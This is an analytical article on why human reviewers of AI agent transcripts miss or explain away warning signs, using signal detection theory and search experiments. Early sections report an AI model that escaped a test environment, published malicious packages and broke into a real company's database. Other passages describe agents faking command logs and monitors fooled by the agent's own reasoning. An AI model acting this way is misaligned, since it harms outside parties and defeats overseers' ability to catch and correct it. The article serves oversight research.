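# How human overseers explain away warning signs they expect to be noise

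## How people review AI behaviour and how a reviewer can miss a warning

Companies that build large AI models also use them as agents, which write code, run commands and search the web to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each agent leaves a transcript, a record of its actions and usually of the reasoning it wrote along the way. Developers check these transcripts for signs that an agent has acted against its instructions or done damage. There are too many for staff to read, so a monitor, which is an AI model or a simpler program, first flags the suspicious ones, and people then review some of those.

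Nearly everything odd that reviewers find has an ordinary cause, such as a software bug or a badly configured test. Reviewers come to expect this, and they are usually right. But a reviewer who attributes an anomaly to an ordinary cause without checking that the cause was present is explaining it away, and will occasionally miss a real warning.

### From an agent's action to a person's decision

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four similar incidents. In one, a security exercise, it gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from it. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed,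 it found a free disposable email service, opened an account at PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

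The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how an agent's activity is usually reviewed. After the agent acts, a monitor reads the transcript and flags suspicious activity. A human reviewer then judges whether the activity is concerning and decides how to respond. A flag is only a mark, made by a person or a machine, that an item may need attention. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, warns that a flag does not establish that the agent went against its instructions, and that the system can both miss problems and flag legitimate work. The reviewer can dismiss a flagged record, deciding that it needs no action, or escalate it, passing it on for further investigation.

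Suppose a reviewer had opened the Mythos 5 record, read that the model took its surroundings for a simulation, and closed the file. That would have been both a dismissal and a miss (a failure to report a real problem). A reviewer would raise a false alarm (a report of a problem where there is none) by reporting an agent for contacting an outside web address when its task allowed that.

Anthropic's staff took the break-in seriously, but for some weeks they explained away a second warning sign in the same record, which was how readily the model set aside evidence that the internet was real. They had found the record in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, told the affected parties and published the incident. Their first account, of July 30, relied on the model's own written reasoning and described the incident as close to an operational failure, in which the model had apparently attacked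 real targets because it believed they belonged to the simulation. The staff later reran the model from points in the transcript with edited evidence, and found that making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did. Anthropic now holds that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that justified carrying on.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of reviewed items that contain a real problem. Here it is about one in 69 million for all the transcripts and one in 1.3 million for those that the first scan picked out. Both figures describe the same seven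 runs, so a prevalence figure means little unless the reader knows which set of transcripts it covers. Both are also minimums, because the count excludes milder misbehaviour and any break-in that the scans missed.

People read only a small fraction of the transcripts that monitors flag. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes routine monitoring of its employees' use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model filtered out common kinds of false positive, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries along with about 20 transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites later figures from Anthropic's own reporting, with people reviewing about 50 of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. The share of flagged transcripts that people read therefore fell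 from about one in 500 to one in 2,000. The two sets of figures may not cover the same activity, because the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how well the human stage works. Developers test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do. In the February report, the monitor caught 91% of 187 such attacks in one test, but the company had not tested the filter that came after it. GovAI objects that a later filter can discard an attack the monitor has flagged before anyone reads it. It asks companies to publish how many synthetic attacks reach a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer escalates. The attacks would then serve as seeded test cases for the reviewer,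 meaning items with a known answer placed among real work to measure or train the people doing it.

Users also review an agent's behaviour, more casually, when it asks them for permission to run a command. In its February report, Anthropic rates this check as weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It says this is likely because the overwhelming majority of such reviews turn up nothing malicious, so users are not very cautious. This explanation is the company's guess about its own staff, not a measurement. It does fit the approval fatigue described in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), in which people who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention.

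Most of this review happens after the agent has acted. According to OpenAI's guide, its monitoring can stop some conversations, but an action may be complete before the monitoring raises a concern. Anthropic has since added live monitors that block actions, and in its tests they reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Wrongly dismissing a live monitor's warning can let the damage happen, while doing so in a later review leaves the damage unexamined and the agent free to cause it again.

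### Never looking, not recognising, and judging harmless

A reviewer can miss a warning sign in different ways. Radiology researchers distinguish three kinds of error, using a classification that Nodine and Kundel based on where readers' eyes had gone. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a review of why people who find one target often miss the next. In a sampling error, the reader's eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they land on it too briefly for the reader to recognise it. In a decision error, the reader looks long enough to identify the abnormality but judges it harmless, as when a radiologist looks at a cancer and decides it is a benign lesion. Sampling and recognition errors are both perceptual errors, in which the reader never registers the abnormality, while a decision error is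 an interpretive error.

A reviewer can miss a warning because it is not in the transcripts they read. Anthropic's July search left out a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access, and staff found them only in August, while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator. The set included the fourth incident, from January, which had been missed because the search did not cover it, not because anyone had misjudged it. Transcripts can also be incomplete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which estimated that around 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets and early terminations. In the 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, agents also learned to fake the record of their commands, creating a mismatch between the transcripts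 and their actions that even a careful reviewer could not detect from the transcripts alone.

Recognition errors are harder to document because they leave no trace. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and somewhere in the transcript of such a run an agent signs up for a disposable email address. A tired reader could read that line without noticing anything unusual. Mitchell and colleagues describe the material as dense, long and scattered across components that can change or disappear, which probably makes such errors more likely.

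Explaining away a warning sign is an error of interpretation, at least when the sign points to a real problem. For example, a reviewer notices that an AI signed up for an email account, finds this strange, assumes the exercise must include a mock email service, and moves on. The reviewer could have settled the question by taking a minute to check whether the service existed outside the exercise. Many such guesses are correct, and whether a reviewer may rely on them depends on how common real problems are and how much evidence it is reasonable to require before raising an alarm.

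Even in radiology, it is hard to tell whether a reader failed to recognise a sign or judged it harmless. Researchers have usually separated the two with a single cut-off in dwell time, the time the eyes rest on an area. Adamo and colleagues point out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so one cut-off will misclassify some misses. In one study they review, radiologists described their search aloud as they read chest films, so the researchers could hear whether a reader had consciously considered an abnormality. Fewer misses counted as decisions this way than under the dwell-time rule. But talking aloud also reduced the number of misses, perhaps because it made the readers more deliberate.

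Something similar must happen when people review transcripts. A reviewer half-notices an oddity, thinks "probably the test set-up", and forgets it a second later. If they wrote down a reason for closing the flag, they registered the sign. Without a note, a later investigator cannot tell whether the reviewer explained the sign away or never registered it. The difference also affects the choice of remedy. Highlighting the suspicious line should help a reviewer who overlooked it, but there is much less reason to expect it to help one who saw the line and had an innocent explanation ready.

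### What radiology and baggage screening have in common with AI review

Few people have studied how reviewers handle AI transcripts, but radiologists have been studying missed findings for more than fifty years, and the working conditions are similar. Someone who reads screening mammograms or watches an airport X-ray belt sees few real problems and many harmless oddities. They soon learn about false alarms, because someone investigates and finds nothing, but they learn about misses late or never. Anthropic's incident from January surfaced in August, and only because an outside evaluator was due to receive the files. Almost anyone would grow more relaxed with this kind of feedback.

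Some evidence suggests that these errors also occur outside medicine. Adamo and colleagues report that university students searching for the letter T among shapes like the letter L tend to miss a second target after finding a first, much as radiologists do, and conclude that the cause is probably a general limit on how people search. However, the students often never look at the target they miss, whereas radiologists usually do, possibly because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, while the letters are placed at random. Since the mix of errors differs this much between two visual tasks, it would be rash to assume that AI review produces the same mix as either one.

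AI review also differs from image reading in more important ways, most obviously because the material is text. A transcript covers hours of work, and the meaning of a command can depend on something the agent read much earlier. Reviewers often get a summary instead of the original, so another model has already selected what to include. Mitchell and colleagues add that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be effectively unanswerable.

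People who review AI agents have no equivalent of a biopsy. When a radiologist suspects a tumour, a pathologist can examine the tissue and usually settle the question. Reviewers can often establish what an agent did, but whether the act was a warning sign may depend on why the agent did it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic read the written reasoning, asked the model follow-up questions, reran it on edited evidence and examined its internal activity. The results were mixed. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed the model's conduct, which suggests that a belief that it was in a simulation did not drive its behaviour. Yet the model did stop when it got unambiguous proof, as one would expect if the belief had some influence. Its internal activity gave only weak evidence of a gap between what it wrote and its internal state. Any study of how people review AI can therefore count missed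 warnings only after someone has planted the problem or experts have agreed on how to label the behaviour.

Unlike a medical scan, a transcript often contains an innocent explanation of the warning sign, written by the agent under review, which makes the sign easier to dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures. Such an explanation can mislead without being deliberately deceptive, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its incidents. When the company tried out new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the fact, they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, though they caught the others, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The staff who wrote the July account had misjudged the same passages. Having a person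 check a monitor's verdict is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds if both rely on the agent's own explanation.

In its February report, Anthropic expected follow-up investigations to catch blatant misalignment, and did not think that Claude Opus 4.6, its main model at the time, could convincingly justify such behaviour. It acknowledged that it had not evaluated how good those investigations were. The July episode does not refute the forecast, because it involved a different model, Mythos 5, but it is a reason to evaluate the investigations.

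Each way of studying how reviewers miss warnings has its own limits. Researchers can use theory to work out when it is sound to discount an anomaly, given how common real problems are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, but theory can't show what tired people do in practice. In a laboratory search task, the experimenter decides how rare the targets are and can isolate the effect of rarity, but a T is easy to tell from an L, so participants have little to explain away. Studies of clinics and inspection lines involve trained people whose mistakes have real consequences. Researchers can often check these people's judgments against a later diagnosis, but can much less often find out what they were thinking. Experiments with people who check AI agents use the right material, but the experimenters have to make problems far more common than they were in Anthropic's logs, because at one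 in a million hardly any participant would see one. Cases that AI developers have recorded come from real work, with problems at their real prevalence, but include only the misses that somebody later discovered and a company chose to publish.

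## When discounting an anomaly is sound reasoning and when it is an error

Escalating every odd transcript would overwhelm investigators, and because almost all of these transcripts are harmless, a reviewer who dismissed every one would almost always be right. The amount of evidence a reviewer should require before escalating depends on how rare real problems are and how much harm false alarms and missed problems do. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the limits of the senses, gives a way to calculate that threshold.

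### How much evidence to demand before escalating

Suppose a reviewer scores every record for how suspicious it looks. Real problems mostly score higher than harmless records, but a few harmless records look alarming by chance and some real problems look innocent. *Beyond detection rate*, an article on sustained attention, explains signal detection theory, in which the reviewer reports a problem whenever the score passes a criterion, the amount of evidence they demand. In the equal-variance version, the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The reviewer's sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. At a d′ of 2 the curves still overlap, so any criterion produces both misses and false alarms.

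Anyone with enough seeded test cases can estimate both quantities. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of real problems the reviewer reports, F is the share of harmless items they report, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. The criterion c is zero at the midpoint between the two averages and positive for a reviewer who demands more evidence than that. A reviewer who reports 84% of the planted problems and 16% of the harmless items has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If a reviewer catches all of five planted problems, z(H) is infinite, so the usual correction treats the score as 5.5 out of 6. False alarms have to count too, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by reporting everything.

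Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a reviewer is right to discount anomalies. If 1% of records contain a real problem, a reviewer who dismisses every record unread is right 99% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same model to overseers of AI recommendations. It points out that accuracy can change because an overseer has become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or because the overseer has become more suspicious, and that these two changes call for opposite remedies.

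The best criterion keeps the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. Each score has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often real problems get that score than harmless records do. If p is the prevalence, the odds that a record contains a real problem are p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio. Escalating is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should therefore escalate when the likelihood ratio is greater than

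β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

which puts the best value of c at ln β divided by d′.

If half the records contain a real problem and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is 1, and an optimal reviewer with a d′ of 2 misses about 16% of the real problems and raises false alarms on about 16% of the harmless records. If the prevalence falls to 1% and the mistakes remain equally bad, β rises to 99. In 10,000 records, the optimal reviewer then misses about 90 of the 100 real problems and raises about 5 false alarms. These misses are justified, though they look negligent, because a criterion at the midpoint would catch 74 more problems but raise nearly 1,570 more false alarms. Dismissing every record unread would lead to 100 mistakes instead of 95, so reading them is hardly worth doing when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

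Most people would say that missing an AI break-in is worse than wasting an investigation. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the greater harm cancels out the rarity of real problems, β returns to 1 and misses return to 16%. The reviewer now escalates 84 real problems and about 1,570 harmless records, so about 19 out of 20 escalations are false alarms. A reviewer whose escalations are mostly false alarms may therefore have set the criterion correctly.

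Moving the criterion reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Better sensitivity can reduce both. If 1% of records contain real problems, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, an optimal reviewer with a d′ of 3 misses about 51% of the problems, and one with a d′ of 4 misses about 20%. Neither raises more than about a dozen false alarms in 10,000 records. In practice sensitivity may matter more than the criterion, because real problems can be far rarer than 1%. Anthropic's first scan left 9.2 million transcripts, of which seven contained a break-in. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion at the midpoint would catch about six of the seven, but would also escalate about 1.5 million harmless transcripts, far more than any company could investigate.

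A high miss rate therefore does not prove bad reasoning. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools laboratory results on whether people demand more evidence when problems are rare.

### When an anomaly has two possible causes

A reviewer who thinks an anomaly is harmless usually has another cause in mind, which a single suspicion score leaves out. *Probabilistic Reasoning as Information Compression by Multiple Alignment, Unification and Search* retells an example by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which an alarm goes off and suggests a burglary. The radio then reports an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm, so a burglary becomes less likely. Confusingly, researchers call this sound inference "explaining away", a term that Druzdzel (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, traces to work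 by Henrion and Pearl in the 1980s. The listener learned of the earthquake from the radio, whereas a reviewer who explains away a warning sign has only assumed that some other cause was present.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain misbehaviour and 2,000 contain a known software glitch. The two occur independently, so 20 records contain both. Either one always produces the same anomaly, and nothing else does. The anomaly therefore appears in 2,080 records, of which 100, or 4.8%, contain misbehaviour.

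A reviewer who checks each anomaly for the glitch finds it in 2,000 of them. Only 20 of those contain misbehaviour, the same 1% rate as among all records. Confirming the glitch therefore removes all the suspicion that the anomaly raised, and dismissing these records is as reasonable as ignoring a record picked at random, although it misses the 20 that contain misbehaviour. The other 80 anomalies have no glitch, and all of them contain misbehaviour. A reviewer who assumes the glitch without looking dismisses these too. The assumption feels safe because it is true for 96% of the anomalies, but a check would have shown that it was false for these 80.

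A real glitch may not produce the anomaly every time, and the anomaly may have causes that nobody has listed. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, describe the usual model, called a noisy-or, in which each cause has its own chance of producing the effect and a "leak" covers unlisted causes. If the glitch produces the anomaly only half the time, the chance that an anomaly reflects misbehaviour is 9.2% before the reviewer checks for a glitch. Finding one lowers it to 2%, still twice the base rate. If instead the glitch always produces the anomaly, but 1% of the records with neither glitch nor misbehaviour also show it for an unknown, harmless reason, the reviewer has 159 anomalies without a glitch, and only about half reflect misbehaviour. Ruling out one ordinary cause therefore leaves strong grounds for escalating but doesn't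 prove misbehaviour.

Finding one cause of an observed effect does not always make another cause less likely. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) includes a theorem on exactly when it does. For two independent causes, the chance of the effect with both present, times its chance with neither, must be smaller than the product of its chances with each cause alone. This condition can fail when the effect is smoke. Fuel and a spark together can start a fire, though neither can do so alone, and smoke also has other sources. An investigator who sees smoke and then finds fuel therefore has more reason to suspect a spark.

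Causes can also occur together. Cruz and colleagues imagine two kinds of mosquito that rarely bite but almost always bite together, so a bite from one makes a bite from the other more likely. If all 100 cases of misbehaviour fell among the 2,000 records with the glitch, 5% of the anomalies would be real both before and after the check. Similarly, the misconfiguration in Anthropic's exercises explained the unexpected internet traffic but also made the break-ins possible, so confirming it could not rule out misbehaviour by the model.

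Laboratory studies of causal reasoning find an error that seems opposite to the reviewer's. Cruz and colleagues report that people who learn that one of two possible causes is present lower their belief in the other by less than the model predicts, and *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists this among three well-known errors. But participants in these studies are told that the cause is present, while a reviewer has to find out. The studies therefore don't measure how a reviewer can go wrong by never checking.

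### How sound discounting becomes an error

Reviewers can apply the theory correctly but misjudge how bad each kind of error is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the things that shape how people interpret a warning. A false alarm means an awkward conversation for the reviewer this week, while a miss may harm a stranger months later, so it would be natural to treat the two as equally bad. In the example with 1% prevalence, suppose a miss is really 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A reviewer who treats them as equal then causes harm equivalent to about 8,900 false alarms in every 10,000 records, compared with about 3,100 under the right criterion.

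Using an outdated prevalence has a similar effect and is harder to notice. A new model may misbehave more often than the last one, or a better monitor may pass on a larger share of real problems. Suppose the true prevalence is now 10%, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, but the reviewer still uses the criterion that suited 1%. In 10,000 records, they miss 903 of the 1,000 real problems. With the right criterion, they would miss 539 and raise about 160 false alarms. The 97 problems they do catch are about 1% of the records, so if they estimate prevalence from confirmed cases, they will conclude that it is still about 1%.

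Expectations also affect how far a reviewer reads. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability in searching* (Fanshawe, 2015) shows how the chance that a target is present depends on the searcher's initial belief and on how much they have searched. In the simplest case, the sign is equally likely to be anywhere in the transcript, and the reviewer always recognises it and stops reading once the chance that it is there falls to 1%. A reviewer who starts from a belief of 10% reads about 91% of the transcript, while one who starts from 2% reads about half. A belief that is too low can therefore make a reviewer miss a sign by stopping before they reach it.

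Assuming an ordinary cause without checking is sometimes reasonable. In the glitch example, the reviewer has to make 2,080 checks to find 80 real problems, or 26 checks for each. At a minute per check, that takes about 35 hours. Assuming the glitch is sensible if missing a real problem would do less harm than losing the 26 minutes needed to find it, and an error if it would do more. Catching a break-in at another company is obviously worth 26 minutes. Some organisations take this decision away from the reviewer by requiring proof of the ordinary cause before anyone may dismiss a flag.

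A reviewer who has accepted an explanation for one anomaly may reuse it for the next, which is an error if misbehaviour makes the next anomaly more likely than the explanation does. Suppose misbehaviour always produces a second anomaly, such as a login from an unfamiliar address, while the glitch does so only 5% of the time. Both anomalies then appear together in 199 records, of which 100 are real. Even where the reviewer has confirmed the glitch, the second anomaly raises the chance of misbehaviour from 1% to about 17%. A reviewer who dismisses it as the same glitch ignores this evidence. If the glitch always produced both anomalies, the second would add no evidence and the reviewer would be right to reuse the explanation. The Mythos 5 transcript contained a series of oddities, from the payment credentials to the malicious package, and a reviewer who accepted at the first one that everything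 was simulated could have used the same explanation for all the rest.

The agent under review may also supply the explanation. If agents offer an innocent reason for 90% of harmless anomalies and 90% of those caused by misbehaviour, the reason has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the reviewer's estimate. If misbehaving agents always offer one and harmless agents do so half the time, seeing one should nearly double the reviewer's estimate of the chance of misbehaviour, from 4.8% to 9.2%. Reviewers rarely know how much more often harmless agents offer such reasons than misbehaving ones do. *Beyond Accuracy* sets out two rival predictions about elaborate written reasoning. It might make errors harder to tell from sound work, which would lower d′, or it might arouse suspicion and shift the criterion.

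A second opinion also helps less when the source has shaped the evidence. If 1% of cases are real problems, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, an optimal reviewer with one reading at a sensitivity (d′) of 2 misses 90% of the problems. A second, independent reading with the same d′ raises the combined d′ to about 2.8 and cuts the misses to 58%. The second reading adds much less if both readers rely on the same account by the agent.

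### How people respond to facts that do not fit

All of this arithmetic treats dismissals as alike. In *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1992) proposed seven ways people respond to a fact that contradicts a theory they hold. The responses differ in whether the person accepts the data, explains them, and changes the theory. In the table, the theory is that an agent is behaving normally, and the notes are invented examples of what a reviewer might write.

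| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | A reviewer's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | No | (none) |
| Rejection | No | Yes | No | "The log is corrupted." |
| Exclusion | Yes, or undecided | No | No | "A network matter, not ours." |
| Abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | "Odd, but there will be a reason." |
| Reinterpretation | Yes | Yes | No | "That's the mock email service." |
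| Peripheral change | Yes | Yes | In minor ways | "It only does this in tests." |
| Theory change | Yes | Yes | Yes | "It is breaking its instructions." |

Explaining away is usually reinterpretation, which means accepting an observation but attributing it to a different cause. When the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that a meteor had caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, their main evidence was a layer of clay unusually rich in the metal iridium. Some scientists accepted the measurement but attributed the iridium to seepage from the limestone above. The taxonomy is useful for AI review because each kind of dismissal rests on a different claim. A reviewer can test whether a log is corrupted or whether a mock email service exists, but has nothing to test when the only explanation is "there will be a reason."

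Chinn and Brewer's experiments are a weaker guide to how common each response is. In the first, 54 undergraduates read about the meteor theory and then about two pieces of evidence against it. Of the 93 responses, 52 rejected the evidence, 29 changed the theory, 8 reinterpreted the evidence and 4 left the matter undecided. Students who had read a fuller case for the theory abandoned it in 23% of responses, compared with 39% for the others. Nobody ignored the evidence, but Chinn and Brewer note that psychology experiments usually make it very hard to ignore. A reviewer with a long queue of flags can easily ignore some of them.

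In the second experiment in *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993), which involved 64 students, only 4 of 32 firm believers in the meteor theory accepted the contrary evidence, meaning that they thought it both valid and inconsistent with the theory. Of 10 students who preferred a rival theory about volcanoes, 6 accepted it. Part of this gap may be sound reasoning rather than bias. The students had just read seven pieces of evidence for the meteor theory, and a person with good reasons for a theory should be more doubtful of a report that contradicts it, just as a reviewer should demand more evidence when problems are rare. In a stronger version of the evidence, scientists had reached the same result by two independent methods. Of the 16 students who rejected this version, 7 attacked one method and ignored the other, which is harder to defend.

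Scientists do not always discount anomalies. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn describe the historical evidence as mixed and cite Kulkarni and Simon, who found that some famous scientists made important discoveries by deliberately pursuing surprising results.

In 2006 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues introduced an account of how people make sense of events. *Data-Frame Theory*, a page on Klein's website, describes this process as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is an explanation that also guides the search for more data. In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) list six things people do with a frame: elaborate it, question it, preserve it, compare it with others, look for a new one, or replace it. Preserving a frame includes explaining data away, playing down contrary evidence, and fixating on a frame that should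 have been dropped.

In one scenario used by Sieck and colleagues, most people noticed an anomaly but few asked what had caused it. American forces in Kosovo had withdrawn the armoured escort from a bus that took Serb students to college, and the number of riders fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10. Of the 60 people asked to think aloud about the story, about 73% recognised the fall as the main problem. But only 10% of laypeople, 4% of trainees and 23% of those with field experience asked why the students had stopped riding, as did two of the four people whom peers had named as experts. Only three participants thought of the true reason, that the students' mothers would not let them go, and experience made no difference to whether people thought of it.

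Other results in the same report are less clear. In an early study with six experts and six novices, the novices were more likely to treat important signals as noise, but a later analysis of largely the same data found that experts spent no more of their time questioning their frames than novices did. In another scenario, about an Afghan governor whose loyalties were in doubt, 77% of people with field experience questioned the evidence that he was hostile, compared with 45% of laypeople. They may have been scrutinizing the evidence carefully or explaining it away, and the percentages don't show which. The groups were small, and Klein's own company did the research.

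The data/frame account has no equivalent of β, so it can't show when someone should give up a frame. It does challenge the signal detection model's assumption that a reviewer who expects noise demands more evidence but sees the same evidence as anyone else. If Klein is right, the expectation also affects what the reviewer looks for and how they interpret what they find, so it could lower d′ as well as raise the criterion. An experimenter can test this by varying how common real problems are and measuring both d′ and the criterion.

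### What counts as a real problem

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. It separates the factors that affect how well people detect errors from those that affect how readily they report them, and sorts both by whether they come from the task, the system or the person. Much of this comes directly from older research. The paper's main addition concerns unfair decisions, where an overseer has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses.

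*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male candidates. These figures are evidence of unfairness, but the overseer or a supervisor often has to decide whether the system is actually unfair. If there were only ten candidates of each sex, the difference would be one person, and a system that gave everyone the same 35% chance would still select fewer women than men about 40% of the time. More data would help show whether the gap is due to chance, but someone would still have to judge how large a gap is acceptable.

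People who review AI agents face the same difficulty whenever a company has not decided what counts as misbehaviour. A reviewer who classified the Mythos 5 run as an operational failure with no sign of misalignment would have agreed with Anthropic's July account but missed a problem according to its September account.

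## Laboratory experiments on searching for rare targets

Psychologists test whether expecting noise only raises the criterion or also lowers d′ by showing volunteers hundreds of pictures, controlling how many contain a target, and calculating both measures from their answers.

### More misses when targets are rare

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search arrays of objects somewhat like airport X-ray images. When half the arrays contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. They missed 16% when one array in ten contained a target, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later studies that found it with letters, driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of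 skin lesions.

Two years later, Wolfe and five colleagues had volunteers look for guns and knives in simulated luggage. As Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) recount in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, misses rose considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because people shifted their criterion and became less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell weapons from other objects, did not change.

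Many other experiments have found similar results. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in about half the displays to one with targets in 30% or fewer. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. The direction is hardly in doubt, though, since Caruso and colleagues expect 95% of future studies to find a shift towards strictness of between 0.1 and 3.5 standard deviations.

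People also give up sooner when targets are rare. In 2010 Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that prevalence affects two separate thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before accepting an item as a target and one for how long the person searches before answering that there is none. Their abstract, quoted by the security writer Schneier in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reports that when 98% of simulated bags contained a target, false alarms rose but "present" answers were no faster, and people took much longer over the rare "absent" answers. This counts against the simpler explanation that people who keep giving the same answer start to give it too fast, which would predict fast, careless "present" answers. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in waves over 1,000 trials. The evidence threshold and the time people took to answer "absent" followed the waves, while d′,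 a measure of how well people distinguish targets from other items, stayed the same.

Because people stop early, they never look at some of the targets they miss. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) cites evidence that most misses of rare targets happen this way. They are sampling errors, like those of a reviewer who closes a transcript halfway through. Answering faster may also reduce sensitivity slightly, even when people don't have to search. Lyu and colleagues showed people a single dot or shape at a time and found that sensitivity (d′) fell slightly in some conditions, for example from 2.59 to 2.33. They suggest that faster answers may explain the drop.

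### Hasty key presses

Experimenters calculate the criterion from key presses, but a person who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again before noticing that the current display contains a target. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), argued that many of the misses in these experiments were slips of this kind. They had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, birds, clothes and food. Each person made 1,400 searches, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays contained a tool. Half of the participants could reverse an answer by pressing a key during the next trial.

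| Prevalence | Misses without the key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

In the 2% block, the ten people with the key saw 200 tools between them, missed about 54, and used the key to correct about 34 of those misses. About 94% of all corrections were of misses. People without the key also slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them of the mistake, which suggests that they sometimes knew they had missed it.

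Signal detection analysis could not have revealed these slips. For the people without the key, the average miss and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.7 in all three blocks, while the criterion rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. Either a stricter standard of evidence or a habit of pressing "absent" would produce this pattern.

Fleck and Mitroff's data are too weak to support their conclusion that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% after corrections when targets were rare, and with only ten people in the group, the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence of no effect. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. In 2015 Hout and colleagues reported that failures of perception contribute to the higher miss rate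 for rare targets.

Haste does not seem to be a general explanation for missing rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), Wolfe's team tried forcing slower responses in 2007 without improving the detection of rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that those participants may merely have waited before starting to search. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues provide better evidence. Participants who were told after each trial whether they had been right sometimes rejected even the clearest targets once targets became rare. People who had never had such feedback did not make these errors, although hasty presses should have caused them in both groups.

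Slips made in haste probably matter more for users who approve an agent's commands one after another than for a reviewer who spends minutes on each transcript. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explains misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Participants in their experiment spent under three seconds on each display.

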